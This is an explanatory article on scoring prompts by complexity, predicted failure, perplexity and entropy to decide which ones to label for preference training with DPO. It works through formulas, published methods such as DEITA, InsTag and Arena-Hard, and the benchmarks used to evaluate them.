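# Scoring prompts by difficulty and complexity to choose preference data for language models

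## What makes a prompt worth labelling

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, then learns from examples of good answers, and later from preferences. A preference is a judgement that one answer to a prompt (the text a user sends to the model) is better than another. Either a person or a second model can make this judgement. Human judgements are slow and expensive, and each new prompt adds to the cost, so developers try to choose beforehand the prompts whose answers are worth comparing.

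A developer might have 20,000 prompts from real users but only enough budget to label 5,000. Some ask for a computer program or a birthday poem, while others are greetings or half-finished sentences. The simplest way to choose is at random, and developers still do this. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a pipeline that took its prompts mainly at random from the data of an earlier training stage. A score for prompts is useful only if the 5,000 chosen with it train a better model than a random 5,000 would.

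*R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) started with a pool of exactly this size, 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. Its filter kept 4,538 of them, based on the quality of the answers. A reward model, which gives an answer a numerical score meant to predict human preference, had to score 64 answers to each of the 20,000 prompts before the filter could discard any. Such a filter shortens training and may improve the data, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. Most experiments on prompt selection also take their labels from a reward model rather than a person, so researchers can label every prompt and select afterwards, which a developer who pays people for labels cannot afford to do.

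### From a prompt to a training step

Suppose that one of the 20,000 prompts asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue, written for a grandmother. The policy, which is the language model in training, generates several answers, and these differ because sampling involves chance. One is clear and correct, another is correct but too technical, and a third is wrong because it gives the sea's reflection as the cause. In the pipeline of the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, the policy produces four answers, a judge model grades each for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and the best and worst are kept. Yu and colleagues applied the same rule to their 64 answers. In the procedure described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the policy produces two answers and a person chooses between them. Each method produces a preference pair, which is a prompt with two answers,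 one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

To learn from such pairs, developers need an assumption about how quality turns into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a} + e^{r_b}} = \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

When a labeller compares two answers to the same prompt, $a$ and $b$, the probability that they prefer $a$ is $P = \sigma(r_a - r_b)$. The rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$ are hidden numbers for how good the labeller finds each answer, and the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the labeller picks each answer half the time. If they differ by 0.2, the labeller picks the better answer about 55% of the time, and if they differ by 2, about 88% of the time. Because $P$ depends only on the difference, two dreadful answers can produce the same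 label with the same certainty as two excellent ones.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, by writing the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities and putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry model:

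$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big]\Big), \qquad h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

- $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the policy, with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ after its prompt.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage.
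- $h(y)$ is positive if the policy now gives the answer a higher probability than the reference does, and negative if it gives a lower one.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy near the reference; Yu and colleagues used 0.1.
- $N$ is the number of preference pairs, the sum runs over all of them, and log is the natural logarithm.

At the first step, the policy and the reference are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and every pair has the same loss, $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ rises from 0 to about 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.63.

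Two features of this loss matter for the choice of prompts. First, it uses only the order of the two answers, so it treats a pair that the judge graded 9 and 8 the same as a pair graded 9 and 2. Second, it gives each pair a weight that starts at one half, shrinks once the policy ranks the answers in the labelled order, and grows if the policy ranks them the other way. This is the right behaviour when the label is correct, but it also means that a wrongly labelled pair keeps affecting the policy long after the policy has learned the others.

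### Three kinds of difficulty

Researchers mean different things by "difficult", and a score that measures one of them may miss the others. This matters because difficult prompts seem the natural ones to spend the labelling budget on.

Some difficulty is visible in a prompt's text. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang et al., 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to count how many of seven qualities a prompt had, including specificity, domain knowledge and multiple components. A prompt would score well on this list if it asked for a program that reads a sales file, removes duplicate rows, totals the figures by region and month, and draws a labelled bar chart. But these steps are routine, a competent policy completes them nearly every time, and the labeller can run the program to see whether it works.

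Another factor is the policy's failure rate on the prompt, which is the share of its sampled answers that fall below a stated standard. A policy that counts poorly will repeatedly fail at "Write a sentence about rain with exactly 23 words", even though the task looks trivial and anyone can check the result by counting. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to a failure rate by sampling ten answers to each prompt and averaging their scores from a reward model, with a low average marking a hard prompt. Difficulty in this sense depends on the model as well as the prompt. When the same prompts were ranked for two different models, the rankings had a correlation of about 0.68, and the hardest quarters, of some 15,000 prompts each, had a little over 9,000 in common.

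Finally, the labeller may have trouble telling two answers apart. "Suggest a name for my bakery" is an easy prompt that the policy will rarely fail, but neither of two pleasant names may be objectively better. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, note that even people find such comparisons subjective. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, measure this kind of difficulty. They used a preference-trained model to compute the reward that DPO implicitly assigns to each answer, and treated a small gap between the chosen and rejected answers as a sign of a hard pair. Their method needs pairs that have already been labelled, so it can't be used to choose which prompts to label.

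Xiao and colleagues sorted the prompts of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, into quarters by average reward, took 200 from each, and had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of the questions. The two groupings agreed in more than 85% of cases, so visible demands and the risk of failure overlap a good deal, at least on that dataset and at the coarse level of quarters. A rating can still fail to separate prompts if most of them receive similar labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), which compared public DPO datasets, reports that most of their instructions are labelled medium or hard. If nearly everything in a pool counts as challenging, a coarse rating gives the developer little help in choosing among prompts.

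### Why the hardest prompt may teach little

Suppose that each answer either succeeds or fails, and that a share $p$ of the policy's answers to a prompt fail. If two answers are drawn independently, the chance that the first fails and the second succeeds is $p(1-p)$. The reverse is equally likely, so the two differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. This probability is 0.50 at $p = 0.5$, 0.18 at $p = 0.9$, and about 0.02 at $p = 0.99$.

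With the budget of 5,000 labels, prompts on which the policy fails half the time would yield about 2,500 pairs with one good and one bad answer. Prompts with a failure rate of 0.9 would yield about 900 such pairs, and those with a rate of 0.99 only about 100. For these harder prompts, almost all the remaining labels would record a choice between two bad answers. The formula is symmetrical, so prompts that the policy nearly always gets right would yield equally few pairs with one good and one bad answer.

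Sampling more answers per prompt reduces this problem. If each answer fails with probability $p$, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure in $n$ answers is $1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$. At a failure rate of 0.99, that chance is 4% for four answers and 47% for 64. A team with a reward model can therefore get usable pairs from prompts that would be too hard for a team that pays people to compare two answers at a time.

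The pass-or-fail model ignores degrees of quality, and the evidence contradicts it on this point. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter policy on different sets of pairs, with answers graded from 0 to 9 by another language model. Pairs whose chosen answer had a grade of 8 or 9 led to benchmark results 9.35 points higher on average than pairs whose chosen answer had 6 or less, though the gaps between chosen and rejected grades had the same distribution. The pass-or-fail model would count many of the better pairs as two successes and predict that the policy learns nothing from them. The variance of pass-or-fail grades is $p(1-p)$, so the model also favours prompts whose grades vary widely. He and colleagues found that prompts with low variance trained the policy best. However, they measured variance across answers from several different models,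 so a wide spread may partly have reflected blunders by the weaker ones. On a ten-step scale, one answer can also be somewhat better than another even when variance is low. The formula remains useful only as a warning about the extremes, where a pair contains no contrast.

The model also assumes that the labeller never errs. Under Bradley-Terry, a reward difference of 0.2 produces the wrong label 45% of the time. Results from He and colleagues are consistent with this. Pairs whose grades differed by two or three points did better than pairs one point apart, by 1.29 points on average, and better than pairs four or more apart, by 5.42. Other researchers disagree about what to do with close pairs. Qi, Xu and Jin keep the pairs with the smallest implicit gap, while *Keep the Best, Forget the REST* proposes filtering out the most ambiguous ones, on the grounds that they can dominate the training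 signal when the reference model is poorly aligned with human preferences. A small gap may reflect a subtle but real difference or no difference at all, and the better policy probably depends on how reliable the labels are.

The formula also doesn't distinguish failures that the policy could learn to avoid from those it couldn't. If all the sampled answers are bad, the chosen answer is only the least bad. Xiao and colleagues found that two models performed worse when trained on the hardest quarter of prompts than when trained on easier ones, though the gap almost disappeared for a stronger model.

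### What each score needs

Four kinds of score are meant to identify useful prompts. A complexity score rates how demanding a prompt looks, using either a language model's direct rating or a classifier trained to imitate such ratings. Predicted failure estimates how often the policy will fail on a prompt, based on its record on earlier prompts. The other two, perplexity and instruction-following difficulty, are calculated from the probabilities that a language model assigns to text.

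Perplexity measures how much a text surprised a model. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each token a probability in the light of the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

One odd word can determine the perplexity of a short prompt. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The average negative logarithm is 1.04, and its exponential, the perplexity, is 2.83. This means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. If the last token is instead a rare name with a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises to 6.3, though the other three tokens are unchanged.

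A developer can compute perplexity for the prompt alone, or for an answer given the prompt. The second version also requires an answer, and the two may rank the same prompts differently. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) compares how predictable an answer is with and without its prompt.

| Score | Prompt text | One answer | The policy's probabilities | Past results | Earliest point in the pipeline |
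|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity score | Yes | No | No | No | Before sampling |
| Perplexity of the prompt | Yes | No | Yes | No | Before sampling |
| Perplexity of an answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | After one answer, before comparison |
| IFD | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | After one answer, before comparison |
| Predicted failure | Yes | No | Depends on the predictor | Yes | Before sampling, once graded answers to other prompts exist |

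The last column gives the earliest point at which each score can be computed, but experiments sometimes compute it later. Yu and colleagues computed both IFD and perplexity on the chosen answer, which is known only after a labeller has compared it with another. Their comparison of the two scores therefore shows which labelled pairs are good to train on. To save labels, a developer would have to compute the scores on an unjudged answer, where they might behave differently.

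### The three benchmarks

Most studies of prompt selection measure success by training a policy on the selected prompts and testing it on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard or WildBench. In all three benchmarks, the policy answers open-ended requests and a strong language model judges the answers.

AlpacaEval 2 compares the policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that each of the policy's answers is better, and the average is the win rate. Such judges favour long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. The paper corrects for this with a regression that models the judge's preferences using the model's identity, the difference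 in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how the policy would have done with answers as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the win rates for the same two requests were 41.9% and 51.6%.

Arena-Hard consists of 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. Li and colleagues began with 200,000 prompts, grouped them by topic, and removed prompts with fewer than six of the seven qualities that GPT-4-Turbo checked for. They then dropped topics with a low average score and sampled evenly from the rest. The scoring cost about 500 dollars at 2024 prices, or a quarter of a cent per prompt. A judge compares the policy's answer with that of a baseline such as GPT-4-0314 on a five-point scale, once in each order because judges can favour an answer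 for its position. A Bradley-Terry model turns the 1,000 judgements into a win rate. The basic score does not adjust for answer length, though Li and colleagues also propose corrections.

WildBench has 1,024 tasks from WildChat. Three language models rated candidate tasks from very easy to very hard. Lin and colleagues dropped those that all three rated easy, and people reviewed the rest. GPT-4-Turbo then grades each answer from 1 to 10 using a checklist of five to ten task-specific questions. The WB-Score subtracts 5 from each grade, doubles the result and averages over the tasks, so a barely acceptable answer counts as zero. Yu and colleagues report values such as 45.6, evidently on a scale ten times as large. A second measure, WB-Reward, compares a model's answers in pairs with those of three baseline models and can treat a narrow win by a much longer answer as a tie.

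Each group compared its benchmark with the votes on Chatbot Arena and found high agreement, but the figures depend on which models are compared and which statistic is used. Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 for the length-controlled win rate. Lin and colleagues used a different correlation on top-ranking models and report 0.89 for the same measure, 0.91 for Arena-Hard and 0.95 for the WB-Score.

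The benchmarks also differ in the length and subject of their prompts. The average prompt is about 165 characters long in AlpacaEval, 406 in Arena-Hard and 979 in WildBench, and Lin and colleagues count more than 57% of Arena-Hard as coding and debugging. The prompts in Arena-Hard and WildBench were chosen using ratings that closely resemble a complexity score. Training prompts picked by such a score will therefore resemble these tests more than randomly selected prompts do, and part of any gain may come from that resemblance. AlpacaEval 2's prompts were not filtered this way, so a gain that appears on Arena-Hard and WildBench but not on AlpacaEval 2 calls for some caution.

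## Complexity scores given by a language model

The simplest way to get a complexity score is to ask a language model to rate a prompt's difficulty from 1 to 10, but the ratings tend to be high and similar. ChatGPT, for example, gave 8 out of 10 to "Create a birthday wish for someone who loves animals." Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported this example in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* and built a scorer that separates prompts more finely, as part of DEITA, their method for choosing instruction-tuning data.

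### Ranking rewritten prompts together

Liu and colleagues built the scorer in four steps:

1. They drew 2,000 prompts at random from Alpaca, a public instruction-tuning dataset.
2. ChatGPT rewrote each prompt to make it harder, then rewrote the result, and so on for five rounds. A rewrite could add a constraint, ask for more depth, replace a general idea with a specific one, or require more steps of reasoning. The instructions limited each rewrite to 10 to 20 extra words.
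3. ChatGPT received the original prompt and its rewrites in a single request, with instructions to rank them by difficulty and score them from 1 to 5. It could give a 6 to a prompt that was too complex for it to answer.
4. Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model, LLaMA-1 7B, to predict these scores from the text of one prompt.

The smaller model makes it affordable to score large pools. Liu and colleagues used it to score about 300,000 examples, but had ChatGPT rate only a sample of 50,000 directly because of the cost. For conversations with several turns, the scorer rates each turn and adds up the results, so a conversation with five trivial requests can score as high as one with a single demanding request.

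The third step spreads out the ratings. Liu and colleagues give two examples, each with four versions of a prompt. One asks for a restaurant review and the other for the birthday wish.

| Version | Review, rated alone (1–10) | Review, rated together (1–6) | Birthday wish, rated alone (1–10) | Birthday wish, rated together (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Second | 8 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
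| Third | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Most elaborate | 8 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

A model that scores a single prompt has nothing to compare it with, and the instructions don't describe what kind of prompt should score an 8. When the model sees several versions of a prompt together, they share a subject and differ only in the added demands. Asking the model to rank them also discourages ties, which would mean choosing among equally rated prompts at random.

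A wider spread doesn't make the ratings more accurate. The third birthday prompt mostly swaps plain words for ornate ones, so that dogs, cats and birds become "canines, felines, avians". It requires hardly anything new, yet its score rises from 2 to 4. The most elaborate version received a 6, which the instructions reserved for prompts too complex to answer, although ChatGPT could surely have written the greeting. The scorer may therefore have learned to recognise rewritten prompts as much as difficult ones. The link between its scores and prompt length needs separate attention.

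Ranking also orders prompts within a group better than it compares prompts across groups. A birthday wish and a statistics problem, each rewritten five times, may get the same score because each came last in its list. The smaller model has to turn these relative scores into a single scale for unrelated prompts.

Liu and colleagues tested the scorer by instruction-tuning a model on the 6,000 examples with the highest scores. They evaluated the model on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversations in which GPT-4 grades the answers. When both methods selected from 50,000 examples of relatively good data, the model's grade was 5.73 with the scorer and 5.16 with direct rating. With a weaker pool, the grades were 5.29 and 4.87. These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of rating prompts together, because direct rating uses ChatGPT's own ratings while the scorer uses a trained model's predictions.

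Random selection from the full pool of good data reached 5.84, slightly above the result of using the scorer to select from 50,000 examples. Selection with the scorer did better, at 6.27, only when it drew on all 300,000. The scorer's value thus seems to depend partly on needing little enough compute to run on a very large pool. All these models were trained to imitate answers, so the gains may not carry over to preference data.

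The scorer also dates from 2023, and its top score reflects what was too complex for that June's version of ChatGPT. A prompt with that score may be easy for a policy trained today.

### Counting tags and ticking criteria

Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*, had ChatGPT label each prompt with tags for its topics and intentions, and used the number of tags as a measure of complexity instead of asking about difficulty. ChatGPT could invent its own tags, so it produced more than 100,000 different ones across a collection of public datasets, many of them near-duplicates such as "information request" and "request for information". Lu and colleagues dropped every tag that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541, and then merged tags with the same form or nearly the same meaning, which left 6,587. Finally, they joined tags that almost always occurred together, such as "mathematics"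 and "math problem", so that one feature of a prompt would not count twice.

A tag count measures breadth better than depth. A request for a program, a table and a summary in French would get several tags even if each part were easy. "Prove Fermat's Last Theorem" might get only two tags, for number theory and proof, although the published proof is more than 100 pages long.

To test whether training on examples with more tags helps, Lu and colleagues built ten sets of 6,000 examples, averaging 6.7 to 16.6 tags each. Training on any of the ten gave a higher MT-Bench score than training on a random selection, which averaged about 4.5 tags per example. Sets with more tags generally did better, but small differences in the average had no clear effect. They suggest this may be because ChatGPT misses some tags and the clean-up removes others. The ten sets also covered every tag in the pool, while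 the random selection covered about 72%, so greater variety may explain part of their advantage.

The Arena-Hard pipeline replaces open-ended tags with a fixed checklist. For each prompt, the judge answers seven yes-or-no questions:

- Does it ask for a specific, well-defined output?
- Does it require knowledge of a particular field?
- Does it have several components or levels of depth?
- Does it require active problem-solving?
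- Does it require creativity?
- Does the answer need a high degree of technical accuracy?
- Does it relate to a real-world application?

Each yes adds one point, so a developer can see why a prompt received its score. But relating to the real world counts as much as requiring problem-solving. When Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo score 75,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, 87.9% had a real-world application and only 34.9% required problem-solving. Almost 18% of the prompts scored at least six, but only 0.2% scored seven, probably because few requests need both creativity and strict technical accuracy. With a cut-off of six, a prompt can lack only one quality, which in practice favours technical problems. Li and colleagues warn that their list of qualities may be biased towards such problems.

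They also compared the scores with how models performed. They sampled 50 prompts at each score and had GPT-4-Turbo judge answers from GPT-4 and a weaker model, Llama-2-70b-chat. GPT-4's win rate rose with the score, and two other pairs of models showed similar trends. High-scoring prompts therefore separate strong models from weak ones, as prompts in a benchmark should. The requirement for preference training is slightly different, since both answers often come from the same policy.

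### The same request scored three ways

Two requests about the same bakery show how the methods differ. The short one is "Suggest a name for my bakery." The long one is "Suggest ten names for my bakery in Leeds. Each must have two words, avoid puns and be easy to say in English and Polish. Explain how to check that no other company has registered the name, and describe a logo in under 20 words."

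The scores below are only an illustration. They follow the rules of each method, but no model produced them.

| Method | Short request | Long request |
|---|---|---|
| DEITA's scale, 1 to 6 | 1 | 4 |
| InsTag's tag count | 1: business naming | 5: business naming, wording constraints, bilingual text, trademark search, logo design |
| Arena-Hard's checklist, 0 to 7 | 2: creativity, real-world application | 5: the same two, plus specificity, domain knowledge and complexity |

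All three methods rank the long request higher, but they would lead to different decisions. Arena-Hard's cut-off would remove both requests. InsTag would give the long request slightly more tags than the average of 4.48 in Lu and colleagues' pool, but far fewer than the average of 16.56 among the 6,000 examples they selected for their main models. With DEITA's scorer, the outcome would depend on how many other prompts scored above 4. None of the scores measures whether the policy would answer either request badly.

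### How far judges agree

A complexity score is of little use if another judge would score the same prompt very differently. In one of the few direct checks of this, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro vote on the qualities of each of 200 prompts. GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the majority 85.6% of the time.

This figure overstates how well the judges agree, because some of their answers would match by chance. Two judges who answered at random, but said yes to each question as often as GPT-3.5-Turbo did on the 75,000 prompts, would still agree on about 58% of the answers. GPT-4-Turbo achieved roughly 28 of the remaining 42 percentage points, or about two thirds.

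Small disagreements matter most near a cut-off. If the 85.6% agreement rate applies to each of the seven questions and errors are independent across questions, all seven answers match the majority for only about a third of prompts ($0.856^7 \approx 0.34$). Some errors cancel out in the total, but a single error can lower a prompt's score from six to five and exclude it. All the judges were also language models, so any mistake they shared would count as agreement.

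Disagreement over individual prompts may matter less once a developer has selected hundreds of them. Li and colleagues repeated the selection with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge, which cut the estimated cost of scoring to about 45 dollars, less than a tenth of the original. The resulting benchmark's ranking of ten models had a correlation of 0.964 with Chatbot Arena's, the same as for the benchmark built with GPT-4-Turbo. Two sets of randomly chosen prompts reached 0.733 and 0.709. This does not show how many prompts the two judges had in common, but it suggests that a cheaper judge can be good enough when only the selection as a whole matters.

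The published checks of InsTag test whether its tags are correct, but not whether prompts with more tags are harder. GPT-4 judged all the tags to be correct in 96.1% of the cases it examined. Three people also reviewed a small sample and found no errors by majority vote, but their individual judgements had a kappa of only 0.47 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Smaller and newer scorers

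NVIDIA's *NemoCurator Prompt Task and Complexity Classifier* is much smaller than DEITA's scorer. It builds on DeBERTa, a compact model that reads text but does not write answers. It sorts a prompt into one of 11 types of task and estimates six features, which it combines into a single complexity score:

$$\begin{aligned}
C = {} & 0.35\,\text{creativity} + 0.25\,\text{reasoning} + 0.15\,\text{constraints} \\
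& + 0.15\,\text{domain knowledge} + 0.05\,\text{contextual knowledge} + 0.05\,\text{examples}
\end{aligned}$$

The first five features range from 0 to 1. Contextual knowledge means background information that the prompt doesn't supply, and the last feature is the number of worked examples in the prompt. In NVIDIA's example, a request to write a mystery about a missing object in a small town scores 0.867 for creativity, 0.056 for reasoning, 0.785 for constraints, 0.226 for domain knowledge and 0.048 for contextual knowledge. The prompt contains no worked examples, so the formula gives $0.303 + 0.014 + 0.118 + 0.034 + 0.002$, or about 0.47.

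The weights have odd consequences. A mathematics problem with the maximum score for both reasoning and domain knowledge, and zero for everything else, would score only 0.40 in total, which is lower than the mystery story. Each worked example adds 0.05 to the score, although examples usually make a task easier. A developer who wants difficult reasoning problems would do better to select on the reasoning feature alone than on the total.

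Unlike DEITA's scorer, which learned from a language model's ratings, the classifier learned from 4,024 English prompts labeled by people. On prompts held back from training, its most likely category matched the human label between 93.7% and 99.7% of the time, depending on the feature. That agreement doesn't show that the weighted total identifies useful training prompts. By default, the classifier reads only the first 512 tokens, so it can miss constraints at the end of a long prompt.

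*Introducing Maxwell TCS v0.2* (Chaubey, January 2025) announced a small model that scores prompt complexity, trained on 66,500 prompts with complexity scores. The developer claims that it performs about as well as models 34 times its size, including DEITA's scorer. Even if this is true, matching an older scorer would not prove that the chosen prompts train a better policy.

*LASER* (2025) trains its scorer on results from evaluating actual models instead of a judge's impression of how demanding each prompt looks. This makes the approach closer to predicting failure than to rating complexity. The developers tried four language models as the basis for the scorer and chose Qwen3-8B, which made the best predictions on their test data.

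Older methods remain in use. *TAG-INSTRUCT* (2025) presents a method for writing more complex instructions and uses InsTag's tagger to measure how well it worked. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025), GPT-4o-mini directly rates each example from 1 to 10 for rarity, complexity, informativeness and overall quality. The pipeline then merges overall ratings of 1 to 4 into one class, and ratings of 9 and 10 into another. GPT-4o-mini receives the answer along with the prompt, so the score is response-based and a developer cannot use it before sampling.

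### How developers use the scores

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used two measures of difficulty to prioritize more complex training examples. One was InsTag, and the other was Llama 3's own rating of each whole dialogue on a three-point scale. Meta applied these measures while cleaning data that already contained answers and was mostly generated by models. A three-point scale leaves many ties, so it works better for removing the easiest examples than for finding the hardest.

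The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes how the Chinese developer 01.AI used complexity scores to create new prompts. The scores reflect the complexity of a prompt's context, the analysis it requires and its demands on the format of the answer. The developers combined high-scoring prompts with passages from high-quality web pages to generate more prompts of the same kind. They also sorted prompts by complexity, clarity of intent and subject, and used these categories to balance the data. A reward model then chose the best and worst answers to each prompt for DPO, so people did not label these pairs.

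People labelled the data in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Two of its four parts, for general and scientific prompts, contain 23,556 of the dataset's 40,476 samples. For these parts, Wang and colleagues grouped the prompts by topic and complexity and drew from each group (stratified sampling). Every sample in the dataset needed three to five independent annotators, so each poorly chosen prompt wasted several human judgements.

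The developers of Llama 3 used scores to favour complex examples, while Wang and colleagues used them to spread their sample over different levels. This choice can have a large effect on a labelling budget. Suppose a judge sorts a pool of 20,000 prompts into five levels, and the developer can afford 5,000 labels.

| Level | Prompts in the pool | Highest scores first | Equal number per level | In proportion to the pool |
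|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, easiest | 6,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 7,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,750 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 5, hardest | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 |

Selecting the highest-scoring prompts first leaves out the two easiest levels, which make up 65% of the pool. Drawing an equal number from each level still gives the hardest prompts four times the share they would have in a proportional sample, but it keeps users' everyday requests. A proportional sample is close to a random one and mainly prevents levels from being over- or underrepresented by chance.

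The first method is also the most sensitive to scoring errors. Easy prompts are so common in this pool that even a small error rate can put many of them in the top level. If the judge wrongly moved 5% of the prompts in levels 1 and 2 to level 5, that level would contain 650 easy prompts and 1,000 hard ones, making it 39% easy. A sample drawn equally from all levels would also include misplaced prompts, but only a fifth of its labels would come from level 5.

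These reports seldom isolate the effect of the complexity score. Yi-Lightning ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena when it first appeared, but its developers had also introduced a new architecture, new training data and a new reward model.

The human judgements in HelpSteer3-Preference are inconclusive evidence that more complex prompts give labellers clearer choices. Annotators often clearly preferred one answer in the general, scientific and coding parts, while judgements in the multilingual part clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, since they came from an older collection, and that easier prompts produce smaller differences between models. But the coding prompts came from the same collection and still produced clear preferences. A different company supplied the multilingual annotators, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that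 those annotators may have been more cautious.

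## Perplexity and uncertainty of the model being trained

Unlike a complexity score, which is the same for every policy, scores computed from the policy's own probabilities depend on the model being trained. They also need no judge. The term "policy perplexity" is used loosely and can mean the perplexity of the prompt, the perplexity of an answer, or the entropy of the policy's distribution over answers.

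### What each quantity measures

Prompt perplexity applies the earlier perplexity formula to the text of the prompt $x$, and is the only one of the three that a developer can compute before generating any answers. For an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens, the other two quantities are

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) &= \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big) \\
H(x) &= -\sum_{y}\pi(y \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)
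\end{aligned}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy's probability and $y_{<t}$ means the answer's tokens before token $t$.

The meaning of answer perplexity, $\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)$, depends on who wrote the answer. A policy mostly samples text that it assigns high probability, so its own answers tend to have low perplexity. If a person or another model wrote the answer, high perplexity may reflect only an unfamiliar style.

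The entropy $H(x)$ covers every answer the policy might give. It is low when nearly all the probability falls on one answer and high when the probability is spread over many. Nobody can add up all possible answers, so researchers sample $N$ of them and use the estimate

$$\hat{H}(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \pi(y^{(n)} \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} T_n \log \mathrm{PPL}(y^{(n)} \mid x)$$

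This estimate, known as predictive entropy, requires several answers but no labels. The right-hand side is the average, over the sampled answers, of the logarithm of each answer's perplexity multiplied by its length $T_n$.

A high value can have several causes. The entries below are plausible guesses, not measurements.

| Prompt | Prompt perplexity | Entropy over answers | Main cause of high values |
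|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of France?" | Low | Low | None |
| "Suggest a name for my bakery." | Low | High for such a short answer | Many acceptable answers |
| "Which case marks the subject of a transitive verb in Burushaski?" | High | High if the policy guesses, low if it repeats one mistake | Unfamiliar topic |
| "sugest nmae fr my bkaery" | High | About the same as for the clean version | Damaged text |

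A developer might want to label the Burushaski question and discard the misspelt one, but prompt perplexity would rate both highly.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Train at the Moving Edge*, used the prompt alone to estimate how uncertain the policy's answers would be. They computed the entropy of the policy's next-token prediction at each position in the prompt and averaged over positions. This prompt entropy depends on the whole prediction, whereas perplexity depends on the token that actually came next, so a typo raises perplexity immediately but changes prompt entropy only through the predictions that follow it. Computing the score and keeping the higher-scoring half of the candidates added 0.82 seconds to each training step, less than 0.4% of the total.

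Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning in their experiments, mainly on mathematics problems, and no preference pairs. They also prove that prompt entropy and answer entropy will usually rank two prompts the same way if the gap between the prompts is large enough. The proof assumes that the two entropies have a roughly linear relationship, which may not hold in a pool that mixes poems, code and half-finished sentences.

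### Selecting prompts and then pairs

An early test of entropy on preference data came from Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. They alternated between selecting data and training on it, so that each selection used the latest policy. For a task in which the policy summarized Reddit posts, one round went as follows:

1. Draw 8,192 prompts at random.
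2. Sample eight answers to each prompt, add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer, and average the eight totals. With the sign reversed, this is the predictive entropy.
3. Keep the 2,048 prompts with the highest entropy.
4. Generate a pair of answers to each remaining prompt and compute the difference between their implicit rewards, $\beta\,|h(y_1) - h(y_2)|$ in the notation of the DPO loss.
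5. Have GPT-4 label the 128 pairs with the largest difference.
6. Return the policy to its starting weights and train it with DPO on all the labels collected so far.

Steps 1 to 3 choose prompts, and steps 4 and 5 choose pairs. With these settings, estimating entropy requires sampling 65,536 answers per round, or 512 per label, which makes sense only if labels cost far more than computing time.

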